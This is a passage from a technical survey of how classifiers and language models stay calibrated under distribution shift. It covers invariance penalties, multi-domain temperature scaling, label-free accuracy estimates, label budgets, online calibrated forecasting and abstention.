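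If color then agrees only 10% of the time, all the models keep their accuracy of 90%. If we read their outputs as probabilities, the penalised model has a confidence of 0.98 when shape and color agree, but is right half the time. When they disagree, its confidence is 0.65, but it is right 99% of the time. Its calibration error is 0.37, compared with 0.30 after ordinary training and zero for the model that uses shape alone. Adding source domains does not fix this as long as color agrees more than about 72% of the time in each.

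Wald and colleagues replace the penalty with one called CLOvE, which sums a measure of calibration error over the domains and is zero only if the model is calibrated in all of them. In the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, it recovers the shape rule, which IRMv1 fails to do. Across 300 models they trained on Colored MNIST by three methods, the average calibration error over the source domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the domain with reversed colors, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

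Wald and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary models with CLOvE on real data. Accuracy at detecting tumors in tissue images from an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, and accuracy at classifying land use from satellite images in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. These gains support using calibration across domains to find stable features. They are less direct evidence for calibration in unseen domains, because the main results report accuracy there and not calibration error. They also caution that their theorems cover only linear models with unlimited data, and they consider failures plausible.

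The theory is less encouraging for flexible networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the source domains and all features elsewhere. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny, and it differs from the best invariant predictor on a fraction of source inputs that shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features. With 1,000 such features, their formula allows a fraction of about 3 in 100 trillion. But on a sufficiently different target, the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input, and its error rate can exceed 97% if the unstable features reverse strongly enough. As with the cartoons, the source domains don't constrain the model where they have no data.

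Finite samples also cause difficulty, because even an exactly invariant feature will have a slightly different measured relation to the label in each domain. When Kamath and colleagues changed the rates in a Colored MNIST example by at most half a percentage point, to imitate sampling noise, a method that enforced its invariance condition exactly returned a predictor that ignored the input. A developer therefore has to tolerate some variation, and the factor of 15 above shows how much harm that can do.

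### Matching feature distributions

Many methods for domain adaptation look for features whose distribution P(Φ(X)) is the same in every domain. Unlike invariance, this condition does not involve the labels, so it is weaker for calibration. In Colored MNIST, half of the images are red in every domain, so the distribution of color is the same in source and target. A model that predicts from color still falls from 90% accuracy in the source to 10% in the target. In the terms of Ben-David and colleagues, the distance d between the domains is zero, but the joint error λ of the best color rule is 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) as evidence that matching feature distributions may not be enough for domain adaptation.

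Matching can also discard a feature whose relation to the label is stable, as it did with the lighting in the cat and dog photographs.

Some methods instead match the distribution of features within each class, P(Φ(X) | Y), across domains. Label shift can still occur, so the confidence stays correct only if the class frequencies also stay the same.

### Recalibrating with several domains

Some methods keep the classifier fixed and use labeled data from several domains to choose its temperature. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) train a classifier on one set of domains and recalibrate it on others. They group the labeled images into eight or nine clusters by their network features and fit a temperature for each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster.

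Yu and colleagues fit a temperature for each domain, then train a linear regression that predicts the temperature from an input's features. The method assumes that the relation between features and the right temperature also holds in a new domain.

The table gives the average calibration error in domains that the methods had not seen. Office-Home and DomainNet contain images in different styles, such as clip art and photographs. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experiments, and GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks taken by different users. Gong and colleagues ran the tests in the first two rows. Yu and colleagues ran the others, and the table shows their results for ResNet-50.

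| Data | No correction | One temperature from the pooled domains | Temperature that depends on the input | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 8.7% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| DomainNet | 17.0% | 7.8% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% | not reported |
| RxRx1 | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% | not reported |
| GLDv2 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% | not reported |

Extra domains reduce calibration error on average. On Office-Home, a temperature fitted only to the classifier's training domain raised the error to 10.5%, while averaging Gong and colleagues' three methods gave 6.5%. Weighted temperature scaling, which uses unlabeled target images, had an error of 9.8% in the paper that introduced it. On RxRx1, the average confidence of Yu and colleagues' model differed from its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points per domain, compared with 13.7 for a single temperature.

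But the gains depend on where the target lies relative to the other domains. Gong and colleagues found the smallest errors for styles in the middle of the range from drawings to photographs, and larger ones at the ends. With the Office-Home photographs as the target, their combined method had an error of 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for the uncorrected model. Yu and colleagues' method did slightly worse than a single temperature in a minority of domains. Using several source domains does not guarantee a good result either, as Dong and colleagues found when they moved a calibrated model to sketches.

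Yu and colleagues also prove a bound that explains the pattern. The error on a new domain is at most the sum of the error on the source domains, the distance from the new domain to the closest mixture of source domains, a term like λ, and a sampling error. Of these terms, the developer can estimate only the source error before she sees the target.

### The choice of features

If the developer knows which features keep their relation to the label in the target, and the source domains cover the values those features take there, the target's calibration is identified without any target data. Under the invariance assumption, the problem is therefore to choose the right features. Data from the source domains can rule out a candidate, as the second domain ruled out color, but cannot show that a remaining candidate's relation to the label will hold in an unobserved domain.

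Assuming an invariant relation is some progress over assuming covariate shift, which unlabeled target inputs cannot refute when overlap holds. It also puts the question in a form that experts can sometimes answer. A radiologist may know that technicians' marks follow local habits without knowing any density ratio. Wald and colleagues' causal model makes the required knowledge explicit by assuming that there are no hidden variables and that the domain can affect the label only through recorded causes. As Kamath and colleagues note, such assumptions are unlikely to hold for the pixels of an image, though they may hold for hidden properties of the scene that a network would have to recover.

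Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that invariance is equivalent to a form of multicalibration whose weights may depend on the label as well as the input. These weights are the density ratios of the possible domains to the pooled data, so choosing invariant features also means choosing which shifts to expect.

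In Colored MNIST, a developer who relies on shape when color would have stayed reliable loses 15 percentage points of accuracy, but her model is still calibrated. If she relies on color and its relation to the label reverses, the model is wrong 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.9.

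## When no assumption can be checked: heuristics, target labels and abstention

Unlabeled inputs cannot confirm that the covariate shift assumption holds, and records from twenty hospitals cannot show that a feature will have the same relation to the disease in the next one. Many developers therefore deploy a model without defending an assumption about the shift. Some rely on how well models stayed calibrated under earlier shifts, or on an estimation method that has usually worked. Others pay for target labels, wait for outcomes, or let the model decline to answer.

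### How far confidence drifts

In the best-known study of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained classifiers on image, text and advertising data, then tested them on inputs increasingly far from the training data. Calibration error grew with the shift. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, helped on clean data but much less under strong shift. Ensembles did best under shift, though their calibration also worsened.

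Calibration still drifts under covariate shift. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against 19 kinds of image corruption. Under random noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two language models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their probability of being right both before and after reasoning about a question. The training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the reward depended partly on how closely the stated probability matched the result. The models then answered questions from GPQA (difficult multiple-choice questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models almost always get wrong). A question has the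 same right answer whichever collection it comes from, so this is a covariate shift, though one with little overlap.

| Questions | Accuracy, 7B | Calibration error, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | Calibration error, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78.0% | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

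The first row slightly understates the models' error, because Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics questions to choose which stage of training to report. Even so, the error on SimpleQA is 11 times the error on mathematics for the smaller model and 18 times for the larger one. The training did reduce the error on SimpleQA, where models rewarded only for correct answers had errors of 0.79 and 0.94. The larger model also stayed calibrated on GPQA, but a developer could not have predicted from the mathematics results that its calibration would hold there and fail on SimpleQA.

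One rival method in the same comparison has the model state its confidence only before it starts to reason. With the larger model, its calibration error on mathematics was 0.023, almost the lowest of all, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracies on the four collections were 82.8%, 61.4%, 62.1% and 4.9%, and its calibration errors were 0.023, 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756. Each error is within 0.01 of the difference between the accuracy and 0.80. The model behaved as if it had learned roughly how often it was right on mathematics and repeated that number everywhere, like the cat and dog model that gives every photograph a confidence of 0.8.

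### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The main practical objection to the argument is that estimates made without target labels are often quite accurate. A developer who has seen several succeed may reasonably ask why it matters that the quantity is not identified.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), a three-step method for estimating a model's accuracy on the target.

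1. Score each held-out source input, for instance by the model's confidence.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source inputs scoring below t equals the model's error rate on the source.
3. Score the unlabeled target inputs, and report the share below t as the model's error rate on the target.

Suppose the model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 source images, and exactly 100 source images have confidence below 0.62, so t is 0.62. If 240 of 1,000 target images score below 0.62, ATC estimates the target accuracy as 76%. For this estimate to be correct, the model must make 240 errors on the target images, but they need not be on the 240 images that score below t. A variant replaces the confidence with the negative entropy, Σ_j p_j log p_j, which uses all the class probabilities p_j.

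The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for that variant and two simpler estimates. Average confidence uses the model's mean confidence on the target as the estimate of its accuracy. Disagreement uses the rate at which two separately trained networks give different answers as the estimate of the error rate. All the models had a temperature fitted on source data. LIVING-17 has 17 classes of living things, each made up of several kinds, and the last row gives results for kinds that were absent from training.

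| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Garg and colleagues report that ATC is 2 to 4 times more accurate than earlier methods. Kalita and Singh found a smaller advantage on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with an average error of 4.9 points for ATC and 9.1 for average confidence. An estimate within five points is good enough for many decisions. ATC also stayed ahead on the new kinds of animal, but its error there was nearly three times as large as on the familiar ones.

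ATC's estimate is exactly right when the share of target inputs scoring below t equals the model's error rate on the target. The developer chooses t so that this equality holds on the source, but it isn't guaranteed to hold on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple model where a classifier combines a reliable feature with a shortcut. The version of that model below uses numbers we chose.

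Suppose a classifier adds two pieces of evidence. The reliable one always points to the true class, with strength uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 3.1. The shortcut has strength 1.1 and points to the true class for most inputs but to the wrong class for the rest. When the shortcut is right, so is the classifier, and the total evidence is at least 1.2. When the shortcut is wrong, the classifier errs if the reliable evidence is below 1.1, which happens for a third of these inputs. ATC sets its threshold at a total of 0.5 in either direction, because a third of these inputs also have reliable evidence between 0.6 and 1.6, which puts their total within 0.5 of zero. This threshold stays correct however often the shortcut is wrong. If the share of inputs with a wrong shortcut rises from 10% to 50%, both the error rate and ATC's estimate rise from 3.3% to 16.7%.

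Now suppose that in the target the reliable evidence never exceeds 1.3, perhaps because the photographs are blurred. The classifier is wrong on 83% of the misled inputs, but only 58% of them fall below the threshold. If half the inputs are misled, the true accuracy is 58%, but ATC estimates it at 71%. Garg and colleagues themselves describe this failure.

### Estimates from agreement

The disagreement estimate can be trusted, on average over inputs, when the networks' combined votes are calibrated. Suppose we train the same network many times with different random starts. For an input x, let h(y) be the fraction of these networks that answer y, and let P(y) be the true probability of class y. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 1 − Σ_y h(y)², and one network errs with probability 1 − Σ_y h(y)P(y). The two are equal if h = P. They are also equal on average if h is calibrated,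 meaning that among inputs with the same h, each class y occurs with frequency h(y). For example, if the networks split 80 to 20 on inputs whose classes split the same way, both rates are 0.32.

However, the calibration has to hold on the target, which is what the developer wanted to find out. If the networks have all learned to tell cats from dogs by the background, they will all give the same wrong label to a cat in a garden, so the estimated error rate on such images will be 0 when the true rate is 1.

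In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) extend the idea to language models, where one model can supply several answers to the same question. They sample two answers to each of a few hundred unlabeled questions and record whether they match. From these matches they learn to predict how often the model would repeat a new answer, and they use that prediction as the confidence. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, its average calibration error was 0.083, against 0.197 for the probabilities the models assign to their own words and 0.268 for the confidence they state when asked. A version trained on correctness labels reached 0.051.

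Their theorem guarantees calibration to self-consistency, meaning the probability that the model repeats its answer. For correctness there is an extra term:

error for correctness ≤ error for self-consistency + E|E[Z − S | C]|

C is the reported confidence, S is the self-consistency, and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the average gap between how often the model repeats its answer and how often it is right, and measuring it requires labels. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95 times in 100 will get a confidence near 0.95 on that question.

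Zollo and colleagues also trained the predictor on one language or subject and used it on another, where even the guarantee for self-consistency no longer holds. The average calibration error was 0.110, still well below the 0.175 for the models' own probabilities. Among collections of factual questions, the error was 0.157.

### What a record of success shows

ATC, disagreement and self-consistency all compute their estimates from labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs, so each gives the same estimate for any two shifts where those data are the same. In the earlier example with one yes-or-no input, the rule "always answer 1" was right 61% or 80% of the time depending on the kind of shift, so any such estimate is off by at least 9.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

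A method therefore succeeds on a benchmark because the benchmark's shifts have some property that the method's estimate depends on. ATC needs errors and low scores to increase at the same rate. Even when unstated, this assumption excludes some targets, just as a cap on the density ratio does. Garg and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that any method that must handle every classifier requires some such restriction, and they state that ATC must fail on certain shifts.

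Kalita and Singh show how narrow the restriction can be. They made small changes to each image, such as a slight blur, and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. For images corrupted by noise, adding this information to the usual confidence scores raised the AUROC by 0.13. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.) The detector that produced this gain was fitted to labeled examples of the same corruption.

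| Labeled data used to fit the detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Only corruptions other than noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images | 0.009 |

Stability under small changes can be even more misleading. On OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans, one network kept its answer under 91% of such changes but was right on only 63% of the scans. The four diagnoses were equally common in the test scans, while nearly half of the training scans were normal. The network recognised 12% of the cases of drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

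Benchmark results can still be useful. A developer who expects blurred and noisy photographs, and knows that ATC came within five points on many blurred and noisy collections, has some reason to trust it on the next one. She is assuming that the next shift comes from the same population as the shifts researchers have tested. That may be fair for camera faults, but it is a poor assumption for fraud, where tactics keep changing to avoid detection (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*).

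Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would still leave calibration open, as the example with one yes-or-no input showed.

### How many target labels are enough

With target labels, only estimation error remains, and for this the developer can do the arithmetic in advance. Suppose she sorts target predictions into ten confidence bins, draws n of them at random from each and has people label them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed accuracy in a bin is further than ε from the true one:

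P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

All ten bins are within ε with probability 95% if the right side is 0.05/10 for each bin, which gives n = log(400)/(2ε²).

| Largest error allowed in any bin | Labels per bin | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 300 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 2 points | 7,490 | 74,900 |
| 1 point | 29,958 | 299,580 |

These numbers hold for any model and any shift, regardless of the number of pixels, the size of the network or the distance between source and target, because they concern only whether each prediction is right, which is a yes-or-no outcome. They are also conservative, because the inequality allows for accuracies near 50%, where outcomes vary most. At an accuracy of 90%, the usual normal approximation gives about 280 labels per bin instead of 1,199. The model's confidence is visible before anyone labels the input, so the developer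 can fill a rare bin without paying for thousands of labels in the common ones.

She needs far fewer labels if the bin estimates only have to be right on average. With n labels drawn at random from the whole target, the expected error in a bin's accuracy, weighted by the size of the bin, is at most ½√(10/n), or 0.05 for 1,000 labels. But this sampling noise looks like miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy near 0.8 in every bin would have a measured calibration error of about 0.03 on those 1,000 labels.

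Fitting a single temperature takes even fewer labels, because every label helps estimate the same parameter. Suppose a two-class model gives half its inputs a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, and that these confidences match its accuracy on each half. A temperature fitted to 100 labels then reproduces both confidences with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. Estimating the two accuracies separately from the same labels gives standard errors of 0.04 and 0.065.

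The saving in labels depends on the miscalibration being of a kind that a temperature can correct. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time at both confidence levels, so that it is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.7. The best temperature is about 1.25, which changes the confidences to 0.85 and 0.66 and lowers the calibration error only from 0.100 to 0.095. More labels do not help, since no temperature can lower the 0.9 and raise the 0.7. A developer with 100 labels might sensibly fit a temperature, and with several thousand she can check whether it corrected the miscalibration.

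### Labels for every class, and for the inputs that fail

A guarantee that has to hold for each class separately requires more target labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* considers setting one threshold per class, so that the prediction sets include each class at least 90% of the time when it is the true one. A developer might want this because coverage can be much lower for some classes than it is overall. In the paper's tests on real shifts, when a classifier moved from clip art to photographs, thresholds from source data covered the true class 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst class. When an action recogniser moved to recordings from a different sensor, coverage fell to 50% overall and to almost zero for the worst class.

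The number of labels needed to find all K thresholds to within ε grows in proportion to K log(K)/ε². The paper proves that no method can improve on this growth when the number of labels per class is fixed. The factor K appears because labels from one class give no information about another class's threshold, and the factor log K appears because all K estimates have to succeed at once. Going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies the total by 20, and halving ε multiplies it by 4.

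With 60 classes, the paper's procedure needs at least 74 labels per class to be useful, or 4,440 in total. If the developer uses the largest of m scores as the threshold for a class, the threshold falls below the true 90% point with probability 0.9^m. The procedure requires this probability to be at most 0.05/(2K) for each of the K classes. With fewer than 74 labels for a class, it can guarantee coverage only by including that class in the prediction set for every input. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds without the joint guarantee, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large.

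The developer cannot request 74 examples of a rare class, because an input's true class, unlike the model's confidence, is unknown until someone labels the input. In a simulation with 345 classes, the quota was 91 labels per class. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labeling 91 × 345 randomly drawn inputs still left 59% of the classes with fewer than 91 labels.

Zhou and colleagues also start with a small number of target labels, but use some of them to train a second model, the audit model, which predicts whether the original model's answer is right. The audit model can use the input, the original model's confidence and other signals. It estimates the correctness rate on the target, which c(x) denotes on the source, so the method needs no assumption about the shift. With two classes, the developer can directly replace the original confidence with this estimate.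 The developer then uses the remaining target labels to set the threshold for prediction sets, which guarantees 90% coverage overall even if the audit model is poor.

Coverage can be right overall and still wrong for a group, as it was for the blood-pressure ranges. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on tumor images, 90% of the target images came from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 labels, every method covered about 90% overall. But ordinary prediction sets, with or without a fitted temperature, covered well under 90% of the images that the model tended to get wrong. Retraining the whole model on the new labels gave large sets for easy and hard images alike, whereas the audited sets were larger mainly where the model was unreliable.

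Their guarantee for the unreliable group is weaker than these results. Suppose the inputs on which the model is truly unreliable make up 20% of the target, and the audit model misclassifies a share e of all inputs. The guaranteed coverage of the unreliable group is then 0.9 − 1.1e/0.2, which is 0.845 for e = 1% but only 0.625 for e = 5%. Barber's theorem shows why it is difficult to estimate a correctness rate from a few hundred labels. The labels that train the audit model also cannot be used to set the threshold.

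### Forecasts that learn from outcomes

A labeled sample describes the target at the time of sampling. If the target keeps changing, the developer may have no stable distribution to sample from. Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, that calibration is possible even then if the forecaster learns the outcome after each forecast.

Suppose a forecaster announces, before each of the model's predictions, the probability that the prediction will be right. If a fixed rule determines this probability from the past, an opponent who knows the rule can always defeat the forecaster by making the prediction wrong whenever the probability is 0.5 or more and right whenever it is less. The gap between forecast and outcome is then at least 0.5 every time, and so is the calibration error. Foster and Vohra's solution is to choose the forecast partly at random.

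1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals, and use only their midpoints as forecasts.
2. For each interval, record the fraction of predictions that turned out right when the forecast came from it. Call the interval too low if this fraction lies above its upper end, and too high if it lies below its lower end.
3. If some interval is neither too low nor too high, forecast its midpoint.
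4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring intervals of which the lower is too low and the upper too high, and toss a weighted coin to choose between them.

Such neighbours always exist in step 4. The bottom interval cannot be too high, because no fraction is below 0, and the top one cannot be too low, so the label must switch somewhere in between.

Let b be the boundary that the two intervals share. Let E be the total, over past forecasts from the lower interval, of the outcome minus b, and let D be the total of b minus the outcome in the upper one. Both are positive. The coin picks the lower interval with probability D/(E + D). A right prediction increases E if the coin chose the lower interval and decreases D if it chose the upper one, and a wrong prediction does the reverse. With these odds, the expected change in E² + D² is at most 1 whichever outcome the opponent chooses. After N forecasts,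 the expected sum of such squares over all intervals is therefore at most N, and it follows that the expected calibration error is at most

1/(2m) + √(m/N)

The bound is 0.07 with 20 intervals and 10,000 forecasts, and 0.015 with 100 intervals and a million forecasts. The opponent may know the procedure and the whole history, but not the next coin toss.

This result is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the always-right and always-wrong worlds can be told apart once outcomes arrive. The forecaster may be badly wrong at first before it corrects itself. Its guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole run. If the last 100 of 10,000 predictions each have a forecast of 0.9 and all are wrong, they add at most 0.009 to the calibration error, although they could be disastrous in a hospital.

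The procedure also does not use the input. It could output 0.78 for every patient, which is calibrated if 78% of predictions are right but does not help a doctor decide which predictions to check. The developer can run a separate copy for each group, such as daylight and night photographs, but each copy then learns from fewer outcomes. With 1,000 forecasts and ten intervals, the bound is 0.15. The procedure also needs the outcome of every forecast. A weather service learns each day whether it rained, but a hospital may never learn whether a patient it sent home was ill.

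### Declining to answer

A model can avoid a confident mistake by not answering. In selective prediction, as Rabanser (2025) calls it in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, the model abstains when its confidence is low. The method depends more on the order of the confidences than on their values. Applying a strictly increasing function to every confidence, as temperature scaling does with two classes, keeps the same inputs ranked lowest. Rabanser stresses that calibration alone cannot fix errors in the ranking. If the cat and dog model gives every photograph 0.8, calibrating it to 0.64 still doesn't separate the night photographs from the rest, so the developer can't use the confidences to withhold answers on them.

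Abstaining when confidence is low gives no guarantee on new inputs, because the confidence may be wrong there. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) obtains a guarantee under arbitrary covariate shift by abstaining on a different criterion. The learner has labeled source data, unlabeled target inputs, and a known family H containing a classifier that is correct on both source and target. The idea is to answer only where all the classifiers in H that fit the source data agree.

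Suppose the inputs are numbers, a single threshold separates class 1 below it from class 0 above it, and the source covers 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1. Even with unlimited source data, every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 fits. The learner answers 1 below 0.4, answers 0 above 0.6 and abstains in the gap, so none of its answers is wrong, whatever the target. For the cat and dog photographs, if H contains both a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background, the learner abstains on a cat in a garden.

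With finite data, the learner gives some wrong answers on the target and sometimes abstains on the source, but both rates shrink roughly like √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of H and n is the number of examples. The abstention rate on the target need not shrink, but it can exceed the source rate by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. If 5% of the target consists of cartoons and the rest matches the source, the learner abstains on little more than 5% of the target. If the whole target lies in the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner always abstains.

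That distance can be large even with full overlap. In the earlier example with 20 measurements, each shifted by half a standard deviation, it is 0.74, so the theorem allows the learner to abstain on about three quarters of the target inputs. It may abstain on far fewer if most of those inputs lie where the remaining classifiers agree.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse the target as a whole. The learner runs a test that compares labeled source data with unlabeled target inputs. If the test passes, it outputs a classifier that labels every input and has a low error rate on the target. If the test fails, it outputs nothing. The test must pass with high probability when the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, so the learner cannot simply refuse every time.

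In the example with the gap, such a learner could choose the threshold 0.5 and count the target inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. If they make up 10% of the target, the learner's error rate there is at most 10%. It would accept this target if the developer tolerates 10% errors and refuse it if she tolerates 5%. Klivans and colleagues give efficient tests for more useful families, such as classifiers that split the inputs with a plane, when the source inputs follow a normal distribution. The definition allows the learner to refuse any target whose inputs differ even slightly from the source's, so a developer who always faces some shift could be refused every time.

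Both guarantees need a single classifier in H that works on the source and the target, and no test on the inputs can check whether one exists. If the target has the same inputs as the source but the opposite labels, the test of Klivans and colleagues has to pass, and the resulting classifier is wrong on nearly every input. The choice of H also determines how often Goldwasser and colleagues' learner can answer. If H contains every possible classifier, the ones that fit the source data disagree on every input the source never covers, and the learner abstains on all of those inputs.

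These methods determine whether the learner should answer, and only indirectly how confident it should be. When the input determines the label, as in the threshold example, the learner's answers should have a confidence near 1. But if two patients with identical readings can have different labels, no classifier can be right about every patient, and a developer who wants calibrated confidence still has to estimate how often the answers are correct.

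Abstention can supply the missing target labels. When the model declines a case, a doctor diagnoses it, which gives a label from a region the source data don't cover. But these labels describe only the declined cases. To find out how often the model's answers are right, the hospital also has to have doctors diagnose a random sample of the cases the model answered.
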